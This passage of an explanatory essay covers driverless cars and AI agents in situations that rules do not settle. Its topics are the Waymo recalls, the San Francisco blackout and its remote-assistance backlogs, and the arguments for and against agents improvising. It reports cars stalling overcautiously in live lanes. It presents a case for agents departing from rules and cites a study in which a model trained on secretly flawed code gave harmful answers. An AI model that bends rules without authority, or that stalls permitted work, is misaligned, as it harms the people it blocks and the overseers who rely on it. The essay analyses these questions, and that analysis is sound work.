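In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether to write three such exceptions into the rules for driverless cars. They asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle past or keep traffic moving. They also asked whether it could exceed the speed limit by the small margin that police tolerate in human drivers, and whether it could ever edge through a group of pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who did not move.

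A written exception could let a driverless car mount the kerb for an ambulance, provided the car can tell that the pavement is empty. Drivers get a margin on speeding only at officials' discretion, and building that margin into software would give driverless cars a higher speed limit. A car that edges through pedestrians relies on the threat of injury, as drivers do in the game of Chicken.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, sets a general standard instead of settling these questions one by one. A vehicle drives itself "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard leaves room for some infractions, but it doesn't give a car permission to commit any particular one. Crossing a solid line where the law forbids it is still an infraction, even if the manoeuvre is sensible.

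The government has to issue a statement of safety principles, which will help it decide which vehicles to authorise for public roads. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In June 2026 the government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles*. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the government expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027. The standard concerns safety, and a car that waits behind a van is usually safe, even if it is a nuisance. This weakens the argument a company could make that its cars should bend rules because careful and competent human drivers sometimes do.

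California instead deals with violations after they happen. Its police had no way to ticket a driverless car, such as the Waymo that made the illegal U-turn. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has let officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the company's permit, can then investigate.

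An officer who sees a driverless car cross the line to pass a van can decide not to send a notice, just as with a human driver, but the company can't rely on that leniency when it writes the software. The car's legal position is clearer if the officer waves it across, because a police officer's directions override the line.

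## Whose signal counts, and when the machine asks a human

A police officer's wave helps only if the car can tell that it comes from an officer. An officer directing traffic can overrule signs and lights. Another driver in a standoff can give up only their own turn, and a bystander can do neither.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a driverless car should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. If the light is working, the car should stay where it is, because the drivers with a green light have the right of way and a passer-by can't give it away for them.

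The passer-by may still know something useful, for instance that the light has been stuck on red for ten minutes. The car can treat the wave as evidence that the light is broken, check, and then follow whatever rule applies to broken lights. Only that rule can give it permission to go. A bystander who signals the car to stop deserves more trust, because stopping needs no special permission and the person may have seen a child behind a van. However, this lets pranksters delay the car.

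Even an officer's signal has limits. Section 36 of the German road code puts police signals above all other traffic rules but doesn't release drivers from their duty to take care. A car that an officer waves on should still brake for a cyclist who hasn't seen the officer. Hogan also imagines police diverting a driverless car onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. A human driver would follow the officer, but the car would have contradictory orders from two authorities.

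The car also has to judge people's authority from their clothes, position and movements. Someone in a bright vest may be a road worker controlling traffic or a cyclist waiting to cross. If the car mistakes the cyclist for a road worker, it could drive through a red light into crossing traffic. It should therefore require stronger evidence of a person's authority when they signal it to go than when they signal it to stop.

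### An officer the car can't see

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and one over junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Hogan treats them as a single recall, but Waymo's statement, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), refers to two. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One press report listed by The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, but that number is from the earlier work-zone recall and was probably used by mistake.

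The recall over junctions where people direct traffic by hand followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably stopped when told to, lost sight of the officer and moved off. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

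Waymo's crash report to NHTSA (2026) describes a similar collision in Austin in May. A Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear and drove in. It collided with a car that an officer had directed into the junction from the side. The Waymo was travelling at 8 mph, and nobody reported an injury. The report doesn't mention whether an officer had told the Waymo to wait, and it doesn't connect the crash to the recall. The Waymo might have been right to go at an ordinary four-way stop, but when an officer is directing traffic, a gap in the cross traffic doesn't mean it's the car's turn.

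An officer's order to stop remains in force until the officer ends it. If the software responds only to what the cameras currently show, it can lose the order when a passing bus blocks the view. It therefore has to store the order, but it also has to detect when the order has lapsed. Otherwise, the Waymo could wait indefinitely for a signal to go after the officer has driven away.

Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses, stopping and then driving on too soon, and the software update meant to fix this may not have worked. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into further incidents, most of which happened after Waymo announced the fix. It's too early to tell whether the update for hand signals works better.

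### Passing the highway patrol

California highway patrol officers sometimes slow all the traffic on a freeway so that debris or a crash can be cleared. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, as this is called, a patrol car switches on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. In November 2026 a Waymo tried to pass the patrol car during a traffic break. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

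Other Waymos had been entering closed lanes. The recall filing that Wilkins quotes describes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" such lanes, and lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software on 6 November to reduce the problem, but three days later three more cars entered coned-off lanes. By Rivers' account, the traffic-break incident happened the next day. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing the danger to construction workers, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent fix. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

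A traffic break has no cones or hand signals, so a planner that recognises only those may treat the patrol car as a slow, erratic vehicle and try to go round it. That may be what happened here, although neither Hogan nor Rivers reports how the software interpreted the scene. Hogan was also confused the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A driverless car could do the same by default whenever a police car with its lights on is moving slowly ahead.

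Judging by their descriptions, neither recall quite covers this case, since one is about closed lanes and the other about junctions. Keeping the cars off freeways prevents the problem there for now, but police can hold back traffic on ordinary streets too.

### How a car asks for help

A car that can't work out what a scene means can ask a person. The process, called remote assistance, typically goes like this:

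1. The car meets something it isn't sure about, such as a traffic light with no lamp lit.
2. It sends a question to staff, who may only have to confirm what it already plans to do.
3. It waits for the answer. Depending on its design and the situation, it may drive on slowly, pull over or stand still.
4. A member of staff looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies.
5. The car checks the reply against what it can see by then, and follows or rejects it.

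A car can be right to reject advice, because the person giving it sees the street over a video link and may miss a cyclist whom the car's sensors detect. But this means that a prompt answer won't always get the car moving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes about the law of automated driving, suggests that during a traffic jam of Waymos in San Francisco, staff may have been able to reach the cars but had no recommendation that the cars would accept.

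Remote staff are better at telling a car whether a traffic light is out than whether it should go now. The answer about the light will probably still be true a minute later, but the answer about going can be wrong within three seconds. A car waiting for a reply at a four-way stop also looks as if it is yielding, so another driver will probably take its turn before the reply arrives.

### The San Francisco blackout

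On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

In Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm their plan first. So many asked at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Smith describes images of Waymos stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, some blocking other Waymos.

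Waymo eventually suspended service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles.

The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle a dark signal, but not how often they failed. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests or stalled cars, or how long the cars waited. If one crossing in a hundred had failed, about 70 cars would have stalled.

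Before Waymo published its account, Smith had considered three explanations. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have managed the requests badly. In its account, Waymo confirms that there were more requests than staff could handle promptly, but doesn't say whether poor management made the delays worse.

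Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It now announced three changes. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency plans with the city and to update its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 of them had already taken.

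The first change is the most promising, because one message can answer a question that hundreds of cars would otherwise ask separately. But it could make things worse where an officer is directing traffic at a dark junction. A car told about the power cut is more likely to treat the junction as a four-way stop, when it should follow the officer's signals. It needs to check for someone directing traffic before it applies the rule for dark signals.

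### When every car asks at once

A small model shows why remote assistance can work well on ordinary days and then fail in a blackout. Suppose a company has 500 cars and 10 staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a question. Together they can answer 20 questions a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for an hour between questions, so about eight questions arrive each minute, and someone is free to answer immediately about 99% of the time.

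In a blackout, each car sends the staff a question after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 500 cars were driving, they would send 50 questions a minute, but the staff can answer only 20. The number of waiting cars therefore grows until only 200 are driving and sending 20 questions a minute. At 20 answers a minute, each of the other 300 cars waits 15 minutes.

In general, if there are *N* cars, the staff can answer *μ* questions a minute, and each car drives for *T* minutes between questions, then the average wait when the staff are always busy is

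*W* = *N*/*μ* − *T*.

The table compares two ways of reducing the wait:

| | Driving time between questions | Staff | Wait for an answer | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 10 | about 30 seconds | about 4 |
| Blackout | 10 minutes | 10 | 15 minutes | 300 |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 10 minutes | 20 | 2.5 minutes | 100 |
| Blackout, half as many questions | 20 minutes | 10 | 5 minutes | 100 |

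In the blackout, cars request help six times as often but wait 30 times as long for it. On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a fallen branch or a badly parked lorry, so few need it at the same moment. A blackout gives them all the same problem at once. A company that staffs for an average day will therefore have too few people to help when stationary cars disrupt traffic most.

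The model is also too optimistic, because it assumes a car can leave as soon as it gets an answer. Suppose car B is stuck behind car A, and both have asked for help. If staff answer B first, B still can't move. By the time A leaves, the scene may have changed so that B has to ask again. Smith warns that poor handling of requests can cause delays to spiral in this way, and that staff may need to free particular cars first. To do that, the company has to treat the cars as one traffic jam instead of answering each separately.

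### Whether stopping in the road is a safe fallback

Smith's main objection is to what a car does while it waits. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, requires a level 4 system to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself when it can't continue a trip. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over. Smith has argued for four years that there should be a minimum standard for this condition. In Smith's view, a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane "in a way that a human driver would not" should arguably count as level 3.

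If a driverless car needs a person's answer to get out of traffic, that person is part of its safety system, even if they never steer it. The company therefore has to plan for the person being busy or out of contact. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover overloaded staff and lost communications, and that involve local officials. Smith writes that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising driverless cars by dealing with these problems.

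In its account, Waymo defends the confirmation checks as cautious and attributes the long waits to an unusually large power cut. It doesn't address the question of levels. An operator could also argue that stopping in the lane is sometimes the safest choice. A car whose sensors have failed may be more dangerous crossing a lane to reach the kerb than standing still, and a street lined with parked cars may have no free kerb. Human drivers also stop in the road when their cars break down.

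These are good reasons not to ban every stop in a live lane, but Smith's wording already allows for a stop that a human driver would also make. They are weaker reasons for letting a working car stand in a junction only because it is waiting for someone to confirm its plan. Waymo later directed its cars to pull over and park, so at least some of them could presumably have done so earlier. A better design might have the car request help before it reaches the junction and, if no answer comes, pull over or proceed slowly under the four-way-stop rule.

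### Software agents that wait for approval

Software agents can also overwhelm the people who supervise them. Suppose one person supervises 20 LLM coding agents and takes a minute to consider each request for approval. If each agent works for 5 minutes between requests, the same formula gives a wait of 15 minutes, with 15 of the 20 agents idle at any time. With that many requests waiting, the person may also start approving them without reading them. If each agent worked for half an hour between requests, the person could keep up.

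An idle agent is usually less dangerous than a car stopped in a junction, but it can still block others. If it locks a shared file before asking a person for approval, no other agent can change the file until that person replies. This is the hold-and-wait condition for a deadlock. The agent should save its work and release the file before it asks. When the approval arrives, it should check that the file hasn't changed, because the person may have approved overwriting a version that no longer exists.

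The agent also needs to know whose approval counts. The person in charge can authorise it to delete a folder. Another agent can give up its own claim to a file in that folder, but it can't authorise the deletion. Nor can instructions on a web page, even if they correctly describe the folder as full of junk.

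## The arguments for and against letting AI agents improvise

People can't approve every step an AI agent takes, so an agent will sometimes reach a deadlock with no one to ask. It can then stop or improvise. Improvising here means acting when no rule or instruction settles what to do, or departing from one that does. Some people want agents to learn to improvise, some want to forbid it, and others want to make it unnecessary. They disagree partly about values and partly about measurable facts.

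### The case for joining in

This argument runs from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Rules leave gaps in which nobody is entitled to go.
2. An agent that won't improvise in a gap blocks other people, which delays them and puts some of them at risk.
3. Refusing to improvise is therefore not the safe choice.

Chater and colleagues hold something like the first premise, since they doubt that fixed rules could cover every variation of a narrow street. Waymo relied on the second premise when it defended its more assertive driving.

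One objection to the first premise is that legislators could write better rules, but the Karlsruhe experiment suggests that few drivers would notice when such a rule applied. A better objection is that in many of the worst incidents, the cars broke existing laws, such as those on what to do at a school bus or when an officer raises a hand.

The crash record seems to count against the second premise, because cautious cars that endangered people should have more crashes. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, adjusting for where the cars drive and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, whoever was at fault. The advantage varies by type of crash:

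| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

In some of the 88 rear-end crashes, a driver may have hit a Waymo that stopped unexpectedly, but the figures don't show who hit whom.

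An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026), also found that the cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Austin was an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. The two analyses may count different kinds of crash.

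This is strong evidence that the cars are seldom in crashes that hurt people, but it doesn't measure obstruction. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. The table therefore omits a crash in which a van swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, as well as any delay the stalled car causes an ambulance.

### What cities know about blocked roads

Cities have only roughly counted obstructions by driverless cars. By August 2023, San Francisco had received reports of almost 600 unexpected stops, and its fire department had logged about 50 cases of interference that year (City and County of San Francisco, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, 2023). In July 2026, the department told ABC7 San Francisco that it had 31 internal reports (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). It didn't give the period they cover,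 so the department's two figures can't show a trend.

Austin logged 248 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2023 and the spring of 2026, according to the Austin Chronicle. They range from collisions to stalled cars, and the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* warns that staff don't validate the reports and may not hear of every incident. The city recorded two collisions in 2024, while the Texas Tribune (2026) found just under two dozen in federal data.

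The best figures come from the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state's utilities regulator, repeats Waymo's disclosure that 829 of its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes in 11 hours. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. The city identified 42 reported incidents over roughly the same hours, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Although a quarter of those reports mentioned several cars, they can have covered only a small fraction of the stops.

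A disabled Waymo made one ambulance 40 minutes late that evening, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. These delays support the premise that a stopped car shifts the burden to other people. They don't show how driverless cars compare with human drivers, who also block ambulances, because none of these sources counts obstructions by both.

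It is also unclear how many of these obstructions improvising would have prevented. On 1 March 2026, ambulances responding to a mass shooting in Austin backed up behind four or five Waymos. The Austin Chronicle reports that police and firefighters waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. They could have cleared the way without improvising, by following the responders' signals.

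A better example for the argument comes from the San Francisco fire department, which told ABC7 San Francisco that fire engines have come nose to nose with a Waymo that detects the siren and stops. Stopping for a siren is often right, but here the car needs to reverse or put two wheels on the kerb.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow yet, because improvising could do more harm than stopping. Suppose waiting does harm *D*, and improvising does harm *H* if the agent has misread the scene and none otherwise. Improvising then does less harm on average only if the chance of a misreading is below *D*/*H*. If waiting delays other people by one minute and a crash is as bad as a 10,000-minute delay, the agent must misread fewer than one scene in 10,000. If the agent is holding up an ambulance and that delay counts as 100 minutes, the threshold rises to one in 100. Moving slowly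 also raises the threshold, because it reduces *H*.

### The case against

Opponents of improvising doubt that machines can meet such a standard:

1. Improvising is acceptable only from someone who reads the situation well and can be held to account.
2. Machines misread the situations that call for it.
3. One flawed policy repeats across a whole fleet.
4. Agents should therefore keep to the rules, and stop or ask when the rules run out.

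The demand for accountability has some official support. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The agency head noted that human drivers who do this face fines and even jail, and rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

A regulator can punish a company more heavily than a court would punish most drivers, although nobody can jail a program. Texas can suspend or revoke a company's authorisation, and *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports new requirements for licensing and emergency plans. A San Francisco supervisor wants companies to repay the city when their cars impede an emergency response. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that two incidents led Waymo to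 halt its freeway rides in every market, whereas no human driver's mistake takes all other drivers off the freeway.

Regulators and cities also need to know what happened, and here the opponents have a stronger point. Waymo gave the state regulator details of its stops during the blackout but claimed confidentiality, so SFMTA can't tell how long the stops lasted or whether they were near fire stations. A federal bill described by SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, would make companies publish data on unplanned stops and blocked emergency vehicles. If a law can close this gap, the gap doesn't show that machines can never be held to account.

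One argument against improvising is that AI agents may misread people's signals. An Austin police lieutenant told a council meeting that officers had noticed self-driving cars struggling with human traffic control since July 2023. The cars obeyed traffic lights more than they obeyed officers. A defender could answer that people misread junctions too, and that nobody records the times a car follows an officer's wave correctly, so these reports give no error rate.

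Misreading a situation is also a problem for an agent that never improvises. A car that follows the rules strictly must obey a police officer directing traffic, but it can't do so if it doesn't recognise the officer. This is a reason not to send such a car where police direct traffic, whether or not it is allowed to improvise.

The worry that a whole fleet will fail at once is harder to answer. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED (*San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*, 2026) that if the first driverless car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". Suppose four human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of being unable to handle a scene. All four will fail one time in 100 million. If four cars run the same program, with the same 1% chance of failing, and see the same scene, all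 four will fail one time in 100.

But uniformity makes repairs faster. Zoox recalled all its vehicles after one drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). If a human driver made that mistake, the other drivers in the city would learn nothing from it. This advantage depends on the company noticing the fault and its fix working, and it is unclear whether Waymo's fix for how its vehicles behave around school buses works.

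Refusing to improvise is also a policy that every car in a fleet shares. In the blackout, cars across the fleet repeated a cautious habit of asking staff to confirm a plan. Because the cars share a policy, it is worth testing what happens when they all follow it at once, but this doesn't favour a cautious policy over a bold one.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Similar concerns apply outside driving. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to act compatibly, from conflict, where their goals differ. The deadlocked philosophers are an example of miscoordination, since they all wanted everyone to eat.

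Agents can also do harm by acting too much alike. Ballestero and colleagues illustrate this with two firms whose AI agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73% of each firm's workers are highly productive. If both read the same type of document, the share falls to 69%, because the agents misjudge the same people.

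Having a different company's model check each exception before the agent acts can prevent shared mistakes only if the two models fail in different cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

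Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a different kind of model helps so little. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that two models wrongly accept, and *ρ* the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured how correlated models' errors are, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, which would raise the 1% in this example to 4.2% and 3.3%. In their data, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9%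 when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different families. Choosing a more accurate checker matters at least as much as choosing one from a different family.

Adding many more models doesn't remove the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. These were 5.2% of the problems, compared with the roughly 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

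These tests used exam questions and factual claims, which are very different from a stranger's wave at a kerb, so we can't infer from them how often two driving systems would misread the same wave. Their results still make it unwise to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

### Whether one exception leads to others

An agent that learns to bend rules in one setting might start bending them in others. When DiSorbo and colleagues trained models on people's explanations for exceptions, some of what the models learned carried over to other situations, but every situation in the study included some reason for an exception.

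*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) shows that bad behavior learned in one task can also carry over to others. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The harmful answers largely disappeared when the training code was equally flawed but the users had asked for it for a security class.

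The model apparently learned from the reasons for the flaws as well as from the flaws themselves. It is therefore probably safer to train agents on exceptions together with their reasons than on examples of broken rules alone. But secretly sabotaging code is very different from overspending by a cent on flour. A more direct test would train an agent to make sensible exceptions about prices and deliveries, then check whether it still asks patients for consent and leaves smoke detectors on.

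### The case for replacing improvisation

The third camp would take the guesswork out of the encounter:

1. Machines can settle turns among themselves by exchanging explicit messages.
2. People need only simple, predictable signals from machines.
3. Machines therefore don't need to improvise.

SAE J3216, a standard that classifies cooperation between vehicles, distinguishes sharing one's position, sharing one's plans, seeking agreement and following directions. Taking turns at a narrow gap requires agreement, which two cars could reach like this:

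1. Each car sends its number, its position and the distance it would have to reverse.
2. Both apply the same rule, under which the car with the shorter distance yields. If the distances are equal, the car with the higher number yields.
3. The yielding car backs out of the way and promises to stay there.
4. The other car moves only after it receives the promise.
5. The yielding car sets off once it sees that the other has passed.

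Messages can get lost, and no fixed number of them can make both cars certain that they agree, because the sender of the last one can't know that it arrived. The procedure avoids this problem by requiring certainty only from the car about to enter the gap. If the promise is lost, both cars wait and the yielding car sends it again. If one message in ten goes missing at random, three attempts in a row will fail one time in 1,000.

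Getting rival companies to adopt the same procedure may be harder than designing it. The City of Austin lists six operators, including the three whose cars blocked one another there in October 2026. A company might also gain by overstating how far its cars would have to reverse, although the other car's sensors could often check this. Regulators could require a common protocol as a condition of a permit. SFMTA has found companies most willing to work with local agencies while a permit decision is pending, and the same pressure might get them to work with each other.

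A protocol also doesn't help when a driverless car meets a human driver, and the great majority of its encounters are with human drivers. If 10% of the cars on a street are driverless, all of them use the protocol and cars meet at random, then 1% of meetings are between two driverless cars and 18% are between a driverless car and a human driver. The protocol would settle only about one in 19 of the meetings that involve a driverless car. The real share may be higher because driverless cars bunch together, as when more than 30 Waymos got stuck in one parking area on 4 July 2026.

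For the remaining encounters, the argument depends on simple signals. A car that always stops clearly and well short of the gap doesn't have to guess what the other driver wants, but it may never get its turn.

The developer could add another fixed rule, such as yielding to three cars and then claiming the next turn. But the fourth driver, who hasn't seen the other three go, wouldn't know it was the car's turn. The car would have to edge forward to show this and then judge whether the driver had understood, which brings back the problem the protocol was meant to remove.

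Software agents can avoid this difficulty when one developer controls all of them. The developer can impose a fixed order for locking files, like the ordering rule for the philosophers' forks. Agents owned by different companies have no common developer, so the companies would have to agree on an order first, like the robotaxi companies in Austin.
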